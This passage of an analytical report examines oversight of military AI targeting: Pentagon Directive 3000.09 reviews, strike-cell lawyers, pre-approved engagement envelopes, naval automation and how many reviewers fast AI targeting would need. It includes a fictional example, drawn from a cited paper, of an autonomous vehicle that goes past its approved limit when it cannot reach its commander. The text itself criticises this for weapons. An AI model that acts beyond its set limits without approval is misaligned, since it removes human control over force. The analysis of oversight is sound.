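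Whether a weapon needs the review can depend on what counts as a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't resolve whether a swarm that then hunts them one by one is still attacking the group that a human chose.

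The classification also depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire attack while an operator only supervises, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. A drone like that can count as semi-autonomous if the armed forces intend to use it only with an operator making that decision. Commanders need the senior approval before they use it with an operator only supervising.

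When a weapon does need the review, the officials mostly look at plans before development and evidence before fielding. They first verify, for example, that the design will keep an attack within the area and time the commander intended, and will stop or ask the operator if it can't. Before fielding, they want realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to fool the system, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

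The emergency waiver covers only the senior review. The duties to test the weapon and to review its legality are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading, an urgent need can waive the three signatures but not the legal review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills, would require the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers.

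There is very little evidence on how well the senior review works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers, and could not establish whether any weapon had been reviewed since. The Pentagon still discloses little about the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

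The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025, and it does not appear to have published an update since the president's 90-day deadline for one passed on 3 September 2026, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Any revision must address the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The vagueness is sensible for a department with hundreds of different weapons, but it gives a reviewer little to enforce.

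### The lawyer in the strike cell

Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. In US forces these advisers are uniformed lawyers called judge advocates, and some sit in the operations centres, or strike cells, from which commanders run attacks. They typically see the target file, the estimate of civilian harm, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and live video if a drone is overhead.

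The commander asks the legal adviser whether the target is lawful and whether the attack needs a higher authority's approval. The adviser must also consider whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether a smaller bomb or an hour's wait would reduce it. The adviser may find no legal objection, or may find one that waiting would or would not remove, for example if a bus near the target is about to leave. An adviser who thinks a lawful strike is a mistake can say so, but that opinion carries no legal weight.

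Lawyers only advise commanders, who decide whether to attack and remain responsible even if the advice is wrong. That advice can still strongly influence the decision. Peter Gersten remembered a lawyer forbidding the strike on Mullah Omar in 2001, but formally a lawyer could only object, so a commander must have accepted the objection. Most commanders would hesitate to attack after a lawyer had told them in front of their staff that it was illegal. Lawyers are more likely to say so if they aren't worried about being fired, but Hegseth dismissed some of the most senior military lawyers in 2025.

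A legal adviser can ask an analyst why they think a house is a command post. If AI software proposed the house, the adviser needs to know what data it used and how often it is wrong about similar houses, and there may be nobody in the room who can answer. Assaad and Dorsey therefore argue that developers should build in ways to explain and audit a system's output from the start, and that models whose output nobody can question are ill-suited to military decisions.

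### How a lawful tool can lead to an unlawful strike

A weapons reviewer asks whether forces could use a system lawfully, while the adviser in the strike cell asks whether a particular attack is lawful. Assaad and Dorsey apply this distinction to Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza. They think both could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the problem was how forces used them, particularly how many targets the systems produced and how quickly.

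Suppose a tool that proposes targets is wrong one time in ten. A reviewer might reasonably approve it, assuming that analysts will check every proposal before anyone attacks. A unit that receives ten proposals a day can spend an hour on each and catch most of the mistakes. If the unit receives 300 a day and commanders act on all of them, many of the mistakes will lead to strikes on the wrong targets. The tool hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it, but the commanders may now be breaking the law by skipping checks they could feasibly have made.

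The adviser can't replace the weapons reviewer either. Nobody in a strike cell can find out in ten minutes that an image model confuses ambulances with army vans when it snows. Engineers have to discover that in testing and tell the unit, or the adviser will approve a strike based on a label that looks normal.

The use of a system can also change after it is approved. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, a video analysis tool that operators gradually adapted for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new review, as should a model that keeps learning after deployment. Hegseth's January strategy makes such reviews harder, because it calls for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to examine a new model, which could behave quite differently from the one the lawyers reviewed.

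The directive requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets can escape this review. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, who directs Oxford's programme on cyber and technology policy, identifies the same gap. She notes that forces already use such software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with the civilian harm. The internal check on the kind of AI that US forces use most visibly therefore consists largely of the commander and the lawyer in the strike cell.

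### When the Pentagon calls testing a "blocker"

Hegseth's strategy weakens the case for in-house review. It tells suppliers to leave the limits to the government, but it also tells the government to remove many of its own checks. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and authorizations to operate (formal decisions to accept the security risks of running a system on a network). They must weigh such risks "as if we were at war".

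The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, though it can't suspend the law of armed conflict. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, as Rosen points out, and so is much of the testing it requires. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, and it is unclear whether the board could waive parts of it or whether only the deputy secretary can.

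The undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sets up the board. He led the negotiations with Anthropic, and his post also makes him one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins. This is not improper, since someone senior has to balance speed against caution. But a reviewer whose other job is to remove obstacles has an obvious reason to treat a review as an obstacle.

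In the most direct critique, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues that the strategy treats speed and oversight as a zero-sum choice and turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. The "any lawful use" clause moves the job of managing risk from the supplier to the government, just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs have shrunk the Pentagon contracting workforce that would do it. The strategy also requires the remaining staff to select models for "objectivity" but gives them no method for judging it.

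The critique should worry even people who think the Pentagon was right about Anthropic. If only officials decide, they need enough staff and test results to decide well.

The department replies that delay is the greater danger. Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", because they can leave troops without something they need. Delay is sometimes the greater danger, since a unit under drone attack may be better off with a mediocre jammer today than an excellent one next year.

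But the reply treats very different checks as the same. When two offices each demand the same security paperwork, they waste time, and a board can end the duplication without harm. A test of whether software can recognize an ambulance produces information that lawyers and commanders need later, and waiving the test doesn't get them that information any faster. The strategy requires officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI and how much people use it, but sets no comparable measure of how often the AI makes mistakes.

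The president's June order is more careful. It calls for "rigorous" testing, standard test methods and a dedicated test range, and it makes commanders responsible for ensuring that accountability keeps up with the technology. Funding may matter more than either document. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

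In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the system must keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut would be responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions.

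## The case for limits approved in advance

A military lawyer can't help much without time to think. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a commander who receives a target from an ally's AI model at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to authorize the strike. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. Nobody has told the commander whether to apply Australian standards or the ally's, so the commander improvises a procedure over two radios. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

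Much of what the commander had to work out that night was predictable, and someone could have settled it weeks earlier. The essay proposes that units write their procedures before they deploy, but a commander would still decide on every strike. A pre-authorized use envelope removes that decision for any use within its limits.

### Why it helps to decide early

A group that has two weeks to write limits can consider them more carefully than anyone could in 90 seconds. Engineers can explain what the sensors tend to confuse, and lawyers can research the law and disagree with each other. Unlike a tired officer's judgement, a draft can also be tested on a month of recorded flights to see what the system would have shot at. If it would have fired at a crop-duster, the group can rewrite the rule before anyone gets hurt.

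Human judgement in combat isn't an especially high standard for software to beat. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, cites an analysis that attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identification, mostly by people. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, also blames overloaded commanders for the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the warship USS Vincennes, which killed all 290 people aboard. He thinks software could identify targets better than people in air defence and air combat, where the surroundings are much less cluttered than a street.

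Approving limits in advance also means that drones don't have to wait for individual approval. A general who could never review 300 drones a day can sign one set of limits for all of them, and the limits still apply if the enemy jams the radio.

Work gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. Approving each attack separately would take 40 operators. Requiring such supervision everywhere might push commanders towards unguided weapons, which need no supervision and could do more harm to bystanders. The example is persuasive partly because a person chose the specific vehicles and the attack ends soon afterwards.

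### What an envelope contains

An envelope is a list of conditions, all of which must hold before a system may act without asking:

1. The target belongs to a named class, described by things that the sensors can measure.
2. The target is inside a defined area, like the border zone of Russia in which Washington let Ukraine use American weapons.
3. The engagement falls within a set time span, such as certain hours of the night.
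4. The expected civilian harm is no higher than a set number, which may be zero.
5. The system's confidence in its identification is at or above a set level.
6. Communications are in a specified state, for example with a working link to an operator.
7. The envelope has not passed its expiry date.
8. Nobody with the power to suspend the envelope has done so. The envelope names these people.

Meeting seven conditions doesn't make up for failing the eighth. Under a points system, a very valuable target could outweigh a doubtful identification.

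Sometimes the system can't determine whether a condition holds, so an envelope needs three outcomes. The system acts if all eight conditions hold and doesn't act if any definitely fails. If none definitely fails but at least one is uncertain, a human decides.

The confidence level is easy to misread. Suppose a detector recognizes 99% of drones and mistakes 1% of birds for drones. If five drones and 500 birds pass in a day, it will raise about ten alarms, about half of them for birds. A commander should therefore set the level by what flies past the base, not by the supplier's test score. The expiry date matters because commanders sometimes loosen limits during a war, as Israel's did in Gaza, and someone has to review the limits when they expire.

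*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such limits into the mission order. A planner drafts the order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can check. Each rule specifies a condition, the act it allows or forbids, and any notice that must be given. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone carries the rules on a dedicated chip. It checks each manoeuvre against them and blocks any that would break them, even when mountains cut its radio link. For some kinds of attack, the order could require approval from software under several different officers, so that a hacker who took over one part couldn't authorize force.

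A commander can't suspend a mission while the drone is out of radio contact, because the cancellation reaches it only when the link returns. Until then, only the limits it took off with can stop it, so permission for a weapon that flies beyond radio range needs to expire very quickly. The design also treats an unauthorized change to the model as grounds for withdrawing permission, which makes sense because the officer signed limits for a particular version. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

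### A gun that guards a base

Suppose that a base uses a radar-guided gun against small attack drones. Its commander might sign this envelope, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Target class | Uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan under three metres |
| Area | Within 3 km of the fence and below 500 m, except over the village to the east |
| Time span | 22:00 to 05:00, when the base keeps its own drones on the ground |
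| Expected civilian harm | Zero, counting falling debris and stray shells |
| Identification | Radar and camera agree with at least 95% confidence, and the target sends no friendly signal |
| Communications | Working links to the duty officer and to air traffic control |
| Expiry | 14 days after signature |
| Who may suspend it | The commander, the duty officer or the air traffic controller |

At 02:10 on the fourth night, a small drone crosses the western edge of the area at 40 metres per second. Radar and camera agree at 98%, there is no friendly signal, the fields underneath are empty and both links work. Nobody has suspended the envelope. All eight conditions hold, so the gun fires. The drone would have reached the fence in 75 seconds. The duty officer could have stopped the gun, but didn't need to use any of that time to approve the shot.

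An hour later, a medical helicopter with a broken transponder approaches from the same direction. Its size puts it outside the target class, so the gun is not allowed to fire on its own, however fast the helicopter approaches. The system alerts the duty officer, who keeps their usual authority under the rules of engagement. The envelope limits what the gun may do alone and does not change the soldiers' right of self-defence.

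At 04:00 the radar reports a small drone with 96% confidence, but fog is blocking the camera's view. A lorry has also stopped on the road underneath, and the system can't detect whether anyone is in it. The system refers the case to the duty officer and marks the doubtful conditions on the screen. If the handover takes 15 seconds, the officer has about a minute, which is enough time to radio the guard at the gate, who may be able to see the lorry, or to wait until the drone has passed the road and then fire.

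The envelope also has to specify what happens if the officer doesn't answer. If silence means "fire", a busy officer approves every request by not answering, so asking protects nobody. If silence means "hold fire", the drone may hit the base. Holding fire seems right here, because the soldiers can take cover and a driver in the lorry wouldn't know to. The commander of a base full of fuel and ammunition might choose differently.

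Twenty drones at once would be harder. If 16 are clear cases, the officer has 15 seconds for each of the other four, instead of three seconds for each of the twenty. But fog could make all twenty ambiguous, and the queue would return.

### How warships already do this

Rules of engagement have long given permission in advance. A soldier whose rules allow returning fire doesn't ask headquarters first. At sea, captains add their own orders. A ship's tactical action officer can direct its weapons on the captain's behalf, and *BATTLE ORDERS*, a set of US Navy teaching notes, advises officers to write down how much latitude the tactical action officer will have in releasing them. It also recommends pre-planned responses, which get weapons ready quickly when a peaceful situation suddenly turns into combat.

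Aegis, the air-defence system on many US warships, turns some of this into software. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, and the system covers everything "from detection to kill". Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* explains that a separate computer applies "tactical doctrine" to the picture of surrounding traffic. Doctrine here means a set of if-then settings in software that the ship controls. Crews enter settings by hand to select the system's automatic reactions, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification. The process runs roughly like this:

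1. Before any threat appears, the watch team enters values such as range, bearing, speed, altitude and course, within the orders that the captain has approved.
2. The radar detects an aircraft or missile and starts to track it.
3. The system automatically queries the transponders of contacts at the ranges and bearings that the team has chosen.
4. It classifies contacts that fit a set pattern. Crews typically use this to recognize airliners, which fly predictably. Another setting removes clutter from the screen so that operators don't waste time on it.
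5. It compares contacts with the team's definition of a hostile and imminent threat.
6. If one matches, the system either readies a missile and waits for someone to press the fire button, or launches the missile itself. This depends on what the team chose in step 1.

A captain can therefore automate nearly everything except the final decision to fire, or automate that too when a large raid would overwhelm the crew. The crew can quickly take back control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a similar automatic mode, and its batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

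The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its range is about one nautical mile, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in roughly six seconds. Crews can aim and fire the gun by hand or let it operate automatically. With only six seconds available, their main decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode.

These settings are based on things sensors can detect, such as speed, height and transponder signals, and don't directly estimate civilian harm. The captain has to judge whether civilians are nearby before turning on the automatic mode, which is manageable in the open ocean but much harder under a busy airway.

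### Command instead of control

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person can watch the system and step in. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong standard for armed forces. Stepping in often requires a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Waiting for a person also gives up the speed that made the system useful.

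Hepworth and colleagues would rather build on mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and leaves the method to whoever carries it out. People then exercise control mainly before deployment, when they design, test and train with the system and write its orders. Hepworth and colleagues argue that because a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment, a chain of responsibility always exists too, and nobody can blame the machine instead of the people who made those decisions.

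Approving limits in advance works well for establishing who is responsible, but it does less to ensure that the machine stays within those limits, as the paper's own fictional example shows. A self-driving vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has chosen one of three routes and told the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it has no signal and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it.

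Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. A good sergeant would have done the same. But when the vehicle reached its limit, it requested guidance, got no answer and went ahead. A weapon that worked this way could attack one more target on the basis that doing so served the commander's purpose. Mission command among people also depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept doesn't apply to machines.

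Blycha and colleagues give their drone a stricter rule. If it reaches the limits in the plan while out of contact, its authority lapses. This seems better for a weapon, because an officer who approves limits needs to know that they won't expand.

### What nobody can know in advance

Proportionality is much harder to approve in advance than a target's speed or position, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change after the commander signs. A family may move into the house next to an ammunition store. A bridge that mattered on Monday may be nearly worthless by Thursday because the enemy has already crossed it. A cap on civilian deaths helps when the expected harm rises, but not when the military advantage falls, since two deaths might be proportionate on Monday and excessive on Thursday.

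Even Work, who supports autonomous action inside authorized limits, says that whoever authorizes an attack needs enough information about its context, including "the presence of noncombatants in the engagement area". A commander who approves limits for two weeks can't know who will be in the area on day nine. Work's two positions are consistent only if the area is small enough and the time short enough that what the commander knew when approving the limits is still true when the weapon fires.

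Some targets, however, need very little of this judgement. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, and stopping it is worth about the same every time, because it saves the people it would have hit. There are rarely bystanders at sea. A captain who decided case by case would almost always give the same answer, and so loses little by giving it in advance. The same was true of CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Work points out that it did not attack surface ships, that friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, and that there was nothing civilian underwater for it to hit.

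The argument is weaker on land, where debris can fall on people. Shooting down a drone above a crowded market might kill more people than letting it hit an empty runway. The approved limits can exclude the airspace over the market, but only if whoever writes them knows where the market is that week. The argument also depends on the system identifying the target correctly. The Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft, so a rule that allowed fire at attacking aircraft would not have saved it.

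The argument fails for most targets on the ground. A missile launcher is as plainly military as the missile it fires, but it may be standing beside a block of flats. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a weapon called LOCAAS to hunt such launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link that let a person approve each attack would have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy another target.

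People are even harder to judge in advance. A commander can't determine two weeks earlier whether someone carrying a rifle will be a soldier or a farmer guarding sheep, or whether a soldier who is a lawful target one minute will be trying to surrender the next.

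## How much time is there to decide?

Limits approved in advance are most attractive when there is no time to ask, as when someone has seconds to decide about an incoming missile. Many military decisions allow plenty of time, and lawyers may have months to examine a new weapon. But AI sends reviewers many more cases, and reviewers with enough time to check one target may not have enough to check a thousand.

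### From seconds to months

In air defence, the speed of the incoming missile or aircraft limits the time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Deciding is harder still when many targets arrive at once. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernization command, imagines 100 drones flying in low and jamming the radar, and doubts that a person could make 100 separate decisions to fire. Defense One (2025) reports that greater autonomy is already "creeping into" land-based drone defence.

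Counterfire, which means shooting back at enemy artillery, allows slightly longer. A gun reveals its position when it fires, and its crew tries to drive away before the reply lands. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) gives the example of a rocket launcher 50 km from its target, a distance the rocket covers in about a minute. Staff have at most another one or two minutes to confirm the detection, check that no friendly aircraft is in the way, approve the strike and send the order.

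Russian forces in Ukraine face the same constraint. According to RUSI's *Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine*, Russia's fastest targeting cycles take three minutes, while others take 30. A shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 km, so a three-minute cycle leaves 105 seconds for everything else. In Breaking Defense's *‘Hard going’* (2024), a senior British official put the Russian response time at three to six minutes and thought it was improving.

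Legal approval takes up only some of those minutes. Artillery staff also have to clear the airspace with other units, whether or not a lawyer is involved. The Lieber Institute article identifies this coordination and checking sensor data as the main limits on speed, although several levels of approval can quickly add to the delay. A reviewer also has little information to assess, because the radar shows where a shell came from but not what is next to the gun or whether the gun is still there.

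Dynamic strikes on other targets can take longer. In a 2021 exercise, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to cut decision-making time from as long as five hours to one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Planned air strikes are much slower. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle in which US planners match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between headquarters' guidance and the strike. This delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He could send some targets through the faster dynamic process, but commanders keep only a few aircraft on alert for it.

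Much of this delay comes from managing target lists rather than from careful review. Staff have kept the lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters struggle to keep their copies consistent. Someone working from an old copy could bomb a building that has since been added to the no-strike list. Better software could make the process faster and safer.

To be useful, a weapons review should finish before the weapon changes again. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) found that the XVIII Airborne Corps and its suppliers developed and tested new versions of Maven in 90-day cycles. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models leaves even less time. Changes at the front can be more urgent still. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a conflict between modifying autonomous weapons quickly to counter enemy deception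 and the duty to review those modifications.

| Decision | Time available or usually taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and drone defence | Seconds | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Counterfire against artillery | Two to three minutes, including the rocket's flight | Lieber Institute |
| Dynamic strikes | Minutes to hours | Lieber Institute; Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Planned targets | Three to four days | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
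| Weapons review | Weeks to months (90 days between versions of Maven) | Probasco |

Physics and the enemy determine how much time there is to decide in missile defence and counterfire, but the armed forces largely set their own deadlines for planned targets and weapons review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that AI will shorten the 72-hour cycle, but a 20-minute review would still fit easily into a 24-hour cycle.

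### How fast AI-assisted targeting has become

On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck at least 1,000 targets from a list that Central Command had kept for a long time, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the list was probably running out. New targets take time to identify, validate and plan for. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

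So 1,000 a day was a peak. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that much of the coverage misunderstood AI's role in the strikes. Even so, the growth is large. In all of February 2024, US forces used Maven to help with about 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to an official whom Nadibaidze and colleagues cite.

Maven's capacity is growing faster than the number of strikes. It could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI, according to a Washington Post report that Rudaw cites. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised its capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. US forces have not come close to striking 5,000 targets in a day, but someone may still have to look at many of the proposals that don't lead to a strike.

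The most widely quoted evidence that AI saves labour comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco reported in a 2024 study that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this in exercises, where nobody had to answer for a mistaken strike. Army leaders' goal in 2024 was to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

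The study is old for this field. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then, and that features still in development in 2024 are now widely used across the armed forces. The newest figure comes from Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the software. According to Rudaw, he said in March 2026 that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, but took one person two weeks for the Iran war. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from 50–100 hours to about five minutes. Even if Sankar is exaggerating several times over, a lawyer who once received a few files a day could now receive hundreds.

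Other claims of faster targeting measure different things. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that AI has cut a target's whole life cycle from days to minutes. Neither figure isolates the time spent on approval.

When the rest of a process speeds up, approval becomes a larger part of the delay even if it takes no longer than before. A 20-minute review is 7% of a five-hour process but a third of a one-hour process. This may be one reason commanders now complain about reviews they used to tolerate.

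### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose that each of 1,000 strikes in a day needs a fresh review. A request arrives every 86 seconds on average, or about 42 times an hour. Suppose also that a review takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), so each reviewer completes three an hour. Thirteen reviewers complete 39 an hour, so the backlog keeps growing. After a day it reaches 64 cases, and a new request waits more than an hour and a half.

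Fourteen reviewers can complete 42 reviews an hour, which is just enough on average. But requests don't arrive evenly spaced, and some take longer to review. Call centres have the same problem when deciding how many people should answer the phones, and they often use a formula called Erlang C. It gives the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. Dividing that chance by the reviewers' spare capacity gives the average wait.

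| Reviewers on duty | Chance that all are busy | Spare capacity (reviews per hour) | Long-run average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Certain in the long run | None | Keeps growing |
| 14 | 97% | 0.33 | 2.9 hours |
| 15 | 69% | 3.3 | 12.5 minutes |
| 16 | 49% | 6.3 | 4.6 minutes |
| 18 | 22% | 12.3 | 1 minute |

Adding a fifteenth reviewer cuts the average wait from 2.9 hours to 12.5 minutes. Fourteen reviewers are busy 99% of the time, so they take very long to clear a backlog. If they start with an empty queue, the average wait takes weeks to reach 2.9 hours, and the wait on the first day would be much shorter.

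Keeping fifteen reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 45 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. That is a lot of lawyers for one headquarters, but not for a force that can bomb 1,000 targets in a day. At that rate, five reviewers on duty would have 7.2 minutes for each case if nobody took a break, and the commander would have to accept reviews that short or let the queue grow.

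How reviewers are organized matters as much as how many there are. If the 15 reviewers are split among three desks, each with five people and a third of the requests, the average wait rises from 12.5 minutes to about 44, because one desk can be overwhelmed while another has nothing to do. Reviewers could easily end up split this way if they hold different security clearances or work for different allies.

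Urgent requests can also go first. If one request in ten is urgent, those requests wait about 90 seconds on average, even with only 14 reviewers. The others wait about 3.2 hours, which is fine for most requests involving buildings. This works only if commanders don't mark everything as urgent.

The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around 20 minutes, and that any reviewer can take any case. It also assumes that reviewers don't get tired or hurry. In war, requests may instead come in bursts when a wave of aircraft takes off, which would make the waits longer.

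The assumption that every target needs a fresh review is probably the least realistic, since lawyers may have reviewed many of them before the war. Someone should still confirm that nothing has changed. The second part of the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) says the Pentagon's law of war manual lists reviewing approved targets "at reasonable intervals" as an example of a precaution. If each check takes two minutes, two reviewers can just about handle 1,000 targets a day, and three can comfortably.

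More staff can therefore remove most of the waiting, but they can't shorten a 20-minute review to three minutes. Even with no queue, only about one review in seven in this model would finish within three minutes, and those would presumably be the easy cases.

### Where each check runs out of time

According to The Republic, Emil Michael said on a podcast that the United States would have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile in the disputed missile-defence scenario. Even if someone at the vendor answered the phone immediately, the caller would spend much of that time explaining the situation.

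The exception Anthropic offered would have made the call unnecessary. Michael said the company offered another for a drone swarm, but he rejected making exceptions this way because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. For a planned target, a 72-hour cycle leaves plenty of time to call a vendor, so only the objections unrelated to time apply to a vendor's veto there.

Military lawyers have a similar problem with very fast decisions. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a lawyer always had a say when Murray and his staff discussed a strike, and those discussions took some time. Murray warned that in a future war of long-range missiles, robots and jamming, "you're not going to have 30 seconds" for this. But even then, lawyers would have time to review planned targets.

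An Army publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service, proposes that lawyers train leaders in advance to act within the law by themselves, so that a message can go straight from sensor to weapon without passing through a legal adviser. This would save time and give the enemy one less radio transmission to detect. The leader would still decide on each strike, but nobody independent would check the decision.

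The law doesn't require a 20-minute review. What counts as a feasible precaution depends on the time available, and the Lieber Institute article explains that the law allows fewer precautions in counterfire if commanders judge in good faith. They are expected to take more when they have longer. This makes sense when an enemy gun is about to drive away. A lack of time is a much weaker excuse when it arises because a headquarters has five reviewers and needs 15, since commanders can strike fewer targets or find more staff.

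Pre-authorized limits have a clear advantage when the time to decide is too short for any useful review, as in missile defence and perhaps some counterfire. They are harder to justify for speed when the delay comes from a queue of requests waiting for review. If a commander has an hour to decide but waits three hours for an answer, adding two reviewers could shorten the wait while keeping the case-by-case check.

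Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with exemptions for weapons that intercept incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. The figure draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of their surroundings. For 1,000 strikes in a day, the delays would total 83 minutes, so the rule would do little to slow a campaign like the one in Iran. But five seconds is rarely enough for an operator who notices that something looks wrong to find out why.

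### The records that would settle it

The armed forces could replace the invented 20 minutes with real data by logging when someone requests approval, when a reviewer starts work and when the answer arrives. They would also need to log when the target was lost or the threat arrived. Some of these times may already be recorded, because Maven can carry a strike request through the chain of command for approval, as Probasco describes.

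If most of the delay is time spent waiting for a reviewer, the remedy is more reviewers or a better queue. If reviews regularly take longer than the decision window even when nobody is waiting, the armed forces need limits approved in advance, or have to give up some of those strikes. If answers usually arrive in time, approval isn't the bottleneck. The log would still omit any cases in which units expected a slow answer and either let a target go or struck it without asking.

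## Do units go around slow approval in targeting?

A unit that expects an answer to come too late can get around the approval process by relabeling the case so that a faster rule applies, going to a different authority, or using a weapon that needs no permission. If units often do this, a slow check protects fewer people than it appears to, and a faster, lighter one might protect more.

Almost all the evidence predates the large-scale use of AI to propose targets, so it shows how people treat approval in general. It also doesn't separate delay from other causes. People may avoid asking because the answer comes late, because it is usually no, because their unit looks down on the people who check its work, or because nobody punishes them for it. Faster approval would help only with the delay.

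### Talon Anvil

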